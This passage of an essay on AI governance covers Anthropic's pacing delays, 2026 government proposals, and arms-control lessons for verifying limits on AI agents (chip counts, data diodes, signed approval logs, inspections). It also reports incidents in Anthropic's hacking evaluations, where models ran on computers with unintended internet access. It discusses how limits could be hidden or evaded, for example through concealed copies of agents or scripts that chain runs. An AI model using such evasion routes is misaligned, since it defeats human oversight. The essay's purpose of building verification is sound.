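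The delay probably achieved very little by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues.

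Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants a law that sets this waiting period at 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm that group's own figures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a much stronger measure, limiting research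 on new capabilities to 15 per cent of companies' computing power. They estimate that this might delay the point at which AI rapidly speeds up its own development by about a year.

Anthropic's delay is useful evidence about the financial cost of restraint, although it doesn't limit what any AI system can do and the company could end it at any time. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading doesn't prove much, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to ruin the company.

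Amodei believes restraint can even be an advantage. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that when they told its competitors so, the competitors became much more interested in that practice. In the power station example, this recruiting advantage would reduce *c* + *s*, perhaps below zero. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in, and objects that Anthropic's approach also draws its competitors into a faster race. Recruiting probably helps most with practices that barely slow a company's products, and less with a limit that makes every customer wait for a reviewer.

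Lifland doubts that the United States can make the risks very small by slowing down unilaterally. He thinks making them that small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

### What governments proposed in 2026

In September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister issued a call for control of the most advanced AI models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. A testing rule that applied to every company would remove the advantage of skipping the tests, much as a law would in the power station example.

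The Paris Call of 9 November relies on promises instead. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. Developers promised to build ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much discretion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

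Britain wants to go further when it leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. It has four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
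- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Paris Call's shutdown mechanisms and the compact's first aim both let people intervene, but neither makes anyone indispensable. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That is a good reason to want some limits that don't depend on a model's training. The institute hasn't yet published its proposed standards, which could include such limits.

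### Where a limited system would be enough

An owner can safely limit its AI system while rivals leave theirs unlimited only if the limited system can hold off an unlimited one. This is an inference from armies, since a country can safely rebuild its army for defence while its rival does not only if the rebuilt army can hold off the rival's. The inference may fail because AI has no equivalent of prepared ground that always favours the defender.

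Limits on AI would probably survive competition best in network defence. A hospital could let an agent disconnect any machine on its own network within seconds, but give it no access to other networks. This limit would not slow the agent's defence, and speed matters. Burnham said the speed and nature of a November attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry suggested that the attackers had used AI. The limit is weaker than it looks, though, because someone could connect the agent to other networks, where it could find the same flaws it finds in the hospital's software.

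A limit on where a system can act also doesn't keep people necessary. The hospital's agent is safe for its neighbours because of where it can act, and it defends well because it doesn't wait for an engineer. An interceptor that can fire only over its own country works the same way. If the hospital required an engineer's signature before every disconnection, the engineer would remain necessary, but the hospital might lose the network. In defence, limits on where a system can act will often survive competition better than a required human presence.

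Nuclear launch is an exception because a country with submarines hidden at sea can keep requiring two people to launch even if a rival automates, as long as the rival's AI can't find the submarines. Patell and Guest cite research suggesting that overcoming nuclear deterrence would be very difficult technically.

A business usually has nothing like those submarines. If an insurer takes two days to settle a claim because a person checks it, and its competitor takes two minutes, the insurer's care won't stop customers from leaving. It can keep its reviewers only if customers will pay for them, the law requires them, or mistakes cost it more than the delay does.

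Research is an even harder case, because a country that has people approve each step of its AI research can't prevent a rival from making a discovery first. If the discovery is a new weapon, the country's existing defences may no longer be strong enough.

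## Whether outsiders could verify the limits

A company that keeps a costly limit only because its rivals keep theirs needs some way to check on them. Limits on armies have been easier to check. Inspectors of conventional forces in Europe could count tanks, but an AI agent's permission to make payments is only a line in a settings file. Agents with and without the permission can run the same model on the same chips and look identical from outside. Even if an inspector reads the file and confirms that the agent can't pay anyone, the company can change the line the next day or run another copy of the agent, with permission to pay, on a server the inspector never saw.

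Ruling out hidden copies is often harder than checking the limits of a known system. Patell and Guest point out that a worried government must be confident both that the AI systems it knows about lack a dangerous ability and that there are no others it doesn't know about. An inspector who examines one server, however carefully, learns nothing about the rest.

### Why proof costs secrecy

Some weapons can be limited without inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did this for battleships, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same governments failed to limit aircraft. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and only someone with access to the factory could tell what it was preparing to build. Britain opposed inspections,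 partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict between proof and secrecy is the main reason why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. An inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns in a war. Here is a much simplified version of their model, with invented numbers. A government gains *G* = 30 if it cheats undetected and loses *L* = 20 if inspectors catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection is at least

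*G* ÷ (*G* + *L*) = 30 ÷ 50 = 60 per cent

Suppose a 60 per cent chance would require inspectors in every weapons factory, and the government considers anything above 40 per cent too dangerous to its defences. Then no inspection suits both sides, even if the government intends to comply.

Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction. But the office that had concealed them also ran his personal security, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. He obstructed inspections of that office and of his palaces. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and their suspicion contributed to the invasion of 2003.

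An AI company might obstruct an inspection for similarly innocent reasons. To confirm that a bank's agents can't move money, an inspector might need to see how the bank's network fits together, which would also help a thief. An inspector with enough access to test a leading model thoroughly might be able to steal it.

### Telling a limited system from an unlimited one

This conflict is much worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception* and explain the differences by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it is higher if converting one into the other takes a long time. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to learn a lot that the agreement doesn't cover.

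| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections are risky but often unnecessary, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Inspections are necessary but tolerable, as with nuclear fuel plants | The "dead zone", which includes drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites |

A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, and American negotiators stopped demanding inspections in arms talks. Satellites moved the other way as they became more capable and more widely used. For example,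 a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the dead zone. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general, but think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI work and could use computers separate from the military's. That may be true of the largest training runs. But the companies most likely to attempt superintelligence also sell general models to the public, so the same staff and data centres may do both kinds of work.

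The two properties can also help compare limits on an AI system's reach. The placements below are inferences and may be wrong, because Vaynman and Volpe compared military with civilian uses, not limited with unlimited versions of one system.

| Limit | Can an outsider tell whether it is in place? | What might an inspection expose? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope, through missing knowledge | Partly, by testing the model, though tests may miss something it knows | The model and its training data |
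| Narrow scope, through missing access | Only by looking inside the owner's systems, and the answer may change in minutes | The owner's network and its weak points |
| Short action horizon | Only from records of when the agent ran and who renewed its permission | Whatever the agent was working on, if the records are detailed |
| Physical presence | Often by looking, and fitting a motor takes time | One room or machine, if the site has few other uses |

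A required human presence is the easiest limit for outsiders to verify, at least at a few specialised sites such as the control room of a power station. An action horizon is harder to check, because forty one-hour runs with a programmer's review after each may look the same from outside as forty runs joined by a script. Owners could make their limits easier to verify by running limited agents on separate machines that do nothing else, much as silos made missiles easier to see.

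### Two missiles that looked alike

Verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces posed a similar problem. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. The two looked so similar from outside that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls them "externally identical". But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads to tell the missiles apart without opening them.

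In the early 1980s, American negotiators asked for inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that the United States couldn't accept this in its own factories. Under the plan that replaced this proposal, Coe and Vaynman write, inspectors would have access to only one production plant on each side, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders dropped their objections after concluding that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence.

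Both sides accepted that some cheating might go undetected. The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that it banned.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement, because no method of examining a model's internals yet produces evidence that every expert would accept. The missile test worked because two extra warheads have a physical effect that their owner can't easily hide. A trained refusal has no such effect, but a few limits on what a system can reach do. For example, an inspector can see that a valve has no motor or that a computer has no network cable.

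### What each method can establish

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 methods for detecting forbidden research, the fullest recent list of ways to check up on AI. Inspectors could probably adapt many of them to limits on agents, but this is an inference and may be too hopeful, because running one agent takes far less computing power than running a research programme.

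Counting chips is the closest equivalent to counting tanks. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres need buildings, cooling and power lines that satellites can see. Inspectors can also use a chip's response time to check its location. If a chip holds a secret key that nobody can copy, a server can send it a random number and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. The method is new but usable, since by late 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays.

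A chip count sets an upper limit on how many agents an owner can run at once, but not on what each of them may do. It also misses small clusters. Scher considers a cluster of eight Nvidia H100 chips effectively undetectable, and cites an estimate that around half of the new algorithms behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than that to develop.

Some limits built into hardware are very mature, while others are speculative. A data diode is a network link with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other, so information can travel in only one direction. Power stations use data diodes to send readings out without letting commands in. An inspector can open the device to check it, although she must also search for other connections. A chip that runs only approved models is much harder to make. Scher notes that similar locks on films and software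 have a poor record. Even with a working lock, an approved model could do harm if its owner connected it to the wrong tools.

Records of computation could show how an owner has used its chips. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Chips would produce signed records showing that a run had stayed below the threshold, without revealing how the developer trained the model. Some chips can already sign a statement of which software they are running. But the owner has physical access to the chip and may be the one trying to cheat. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Scher thinks most methods of checking chip use still need a lot of research.

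Inspectors also cannot tell from the size of a training run whether an agent stops every hour. They would need records of the agent's work. Scher suggests having software read such records and report only violations, so that no person sees the rest. But this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every cluster that could run the agent.

Inspecting sites and interviewing staff require no new technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for some AI companies. A resident inspector could check the valve or the missing cable without warning, so the owner couldn't remove the limit and restore it before each inspection.

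Staff can also reveal systems that no inspector knew to look for. Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as the best means of finding secret projects. America's financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could quickly adopt a similar scheme. The scheme would become less effective as AI took over the work, though, because a secret project with five employees has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 500. Governments may also hesitate to use the powers they have. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

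### Proving that a person approved

An owner could also keep a log of human approvals that nobody can secretly alter. Suppose the pharmacist in the vaccine example has to sign every order with her own key. Each log entry contains the order, the time, her signature and a *hash* of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If the company later changes entry 312, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 313. The company would then have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change, so an inspector collects the latest hash every evening. She can't read the orders from it, but she can use it later to check whether anyone has changed them.

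The technique is mature. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required websites' new security certificates to appear in public logs of this kind. Scher mentions a signed ledger of AI companies' code, and a ledger of approvals would work much the same way.

Even a perfect log would not show whether someone else used the pharmacist's key or whether she signed without reading. It would also omit any orders the company placed but never entered. The inspector could look for missing entries by asking the wholesaler for its own count. If the wholesaler delivered 612 orders and the log contains 600 approvals, 12 orders went out without the pharmacist's approval.

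The inspector would need other tests to find out whether the approvals mean anything. She could compare when each order appeared with when the pharmacist signed it, to see whether the review took five minutes or five seconds. She could add a few absurd orders, such as 4,000 doses for a small clinic, and count how many the pharmacist rejects. Or she could ask the pharmacist to refuse a genuine order and see whether it goes through anyway. If all the pharmacists refused together, this would be the most direct test of whether they are indispensable. These tests are suggestions, not established practice, but none requires new technology.

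### When the owner is wrong

Most of these methods are designed to catch an owner who is lying, but an honest owner can also be mistaken. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of its models' hacking skills on computers that an outside partner had set up. A misconfiguration had left the computers connected to the internet, although Anthropic believed they were offline and had told the models so. Neither company knew about the connection until late July 2026, when Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents.

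In September, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that even that review had missed a set of tests that were also connected. It found them in August while collecting records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The tests included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

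In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff could therefore have sincerely signed a false statement that these tests were offline. Scher suggests asking at least five employees from different departments to certify that their company is complying with the rules. That makes lying harder, but it doesn't help if all five share a mistaken belief.

Testing the limit itself is safer. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began, and watching the logs while they ran, would have revealed the problem sooner. In a simple check, an inspector could have each computer try to contact an outside address. If any computer gets an answer, the limit isn't there. If none does, the evidence is weaker, because another route may be open, so the inspector should try several routes and repeat the test whenever the set-up changes. She could do this without seeing the model or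 its work, so it would expose very few secrets.

METR's investigation goes much deeper, because Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to records and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. A company can accept this from an investigator that doesn't compete with it, but rival governments would find it harder to agree on an investigator they both trusted. Coe and Vaynman point out that the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq for spying.

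### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley argues that both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt to accept. An agreement on AI would face the same argument, since its opponents could always say there might be another hidden server.

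Better monitoring might make agreement harder. Software that can detect a forbidden training run from records of chips and electricity may also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Daley describes a vicious circle in which the inspected side fears this and offers less data, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the fear grows. Daley proposes inspections that reveal only the answer to the agreed question and let the inspected side check what information the inspectors took away. The neutron measurement came close to this, but Daley concedes that nobody has shown the approach would work for large AI data centres against a determined state.

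Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI rather than what their systems can do. Outsiders could then watch for harmful actions without inspecting any software, but they could respond only after the harm. Businesses can sometimes do better, because a gatekeeper such as the vaccine wholesaler can reject unsigned orders before they cause harm, without inspecting anyone's agents. A bank could do the same with payments. Two hostile states usually have no such gatekeeper between them.

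The 1963 negotiators banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests. Governments could similarly start with the limits on AI that are easiest to check, such as requiring two people in a power station's control room, and leave software permissions for later. But the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests underground.
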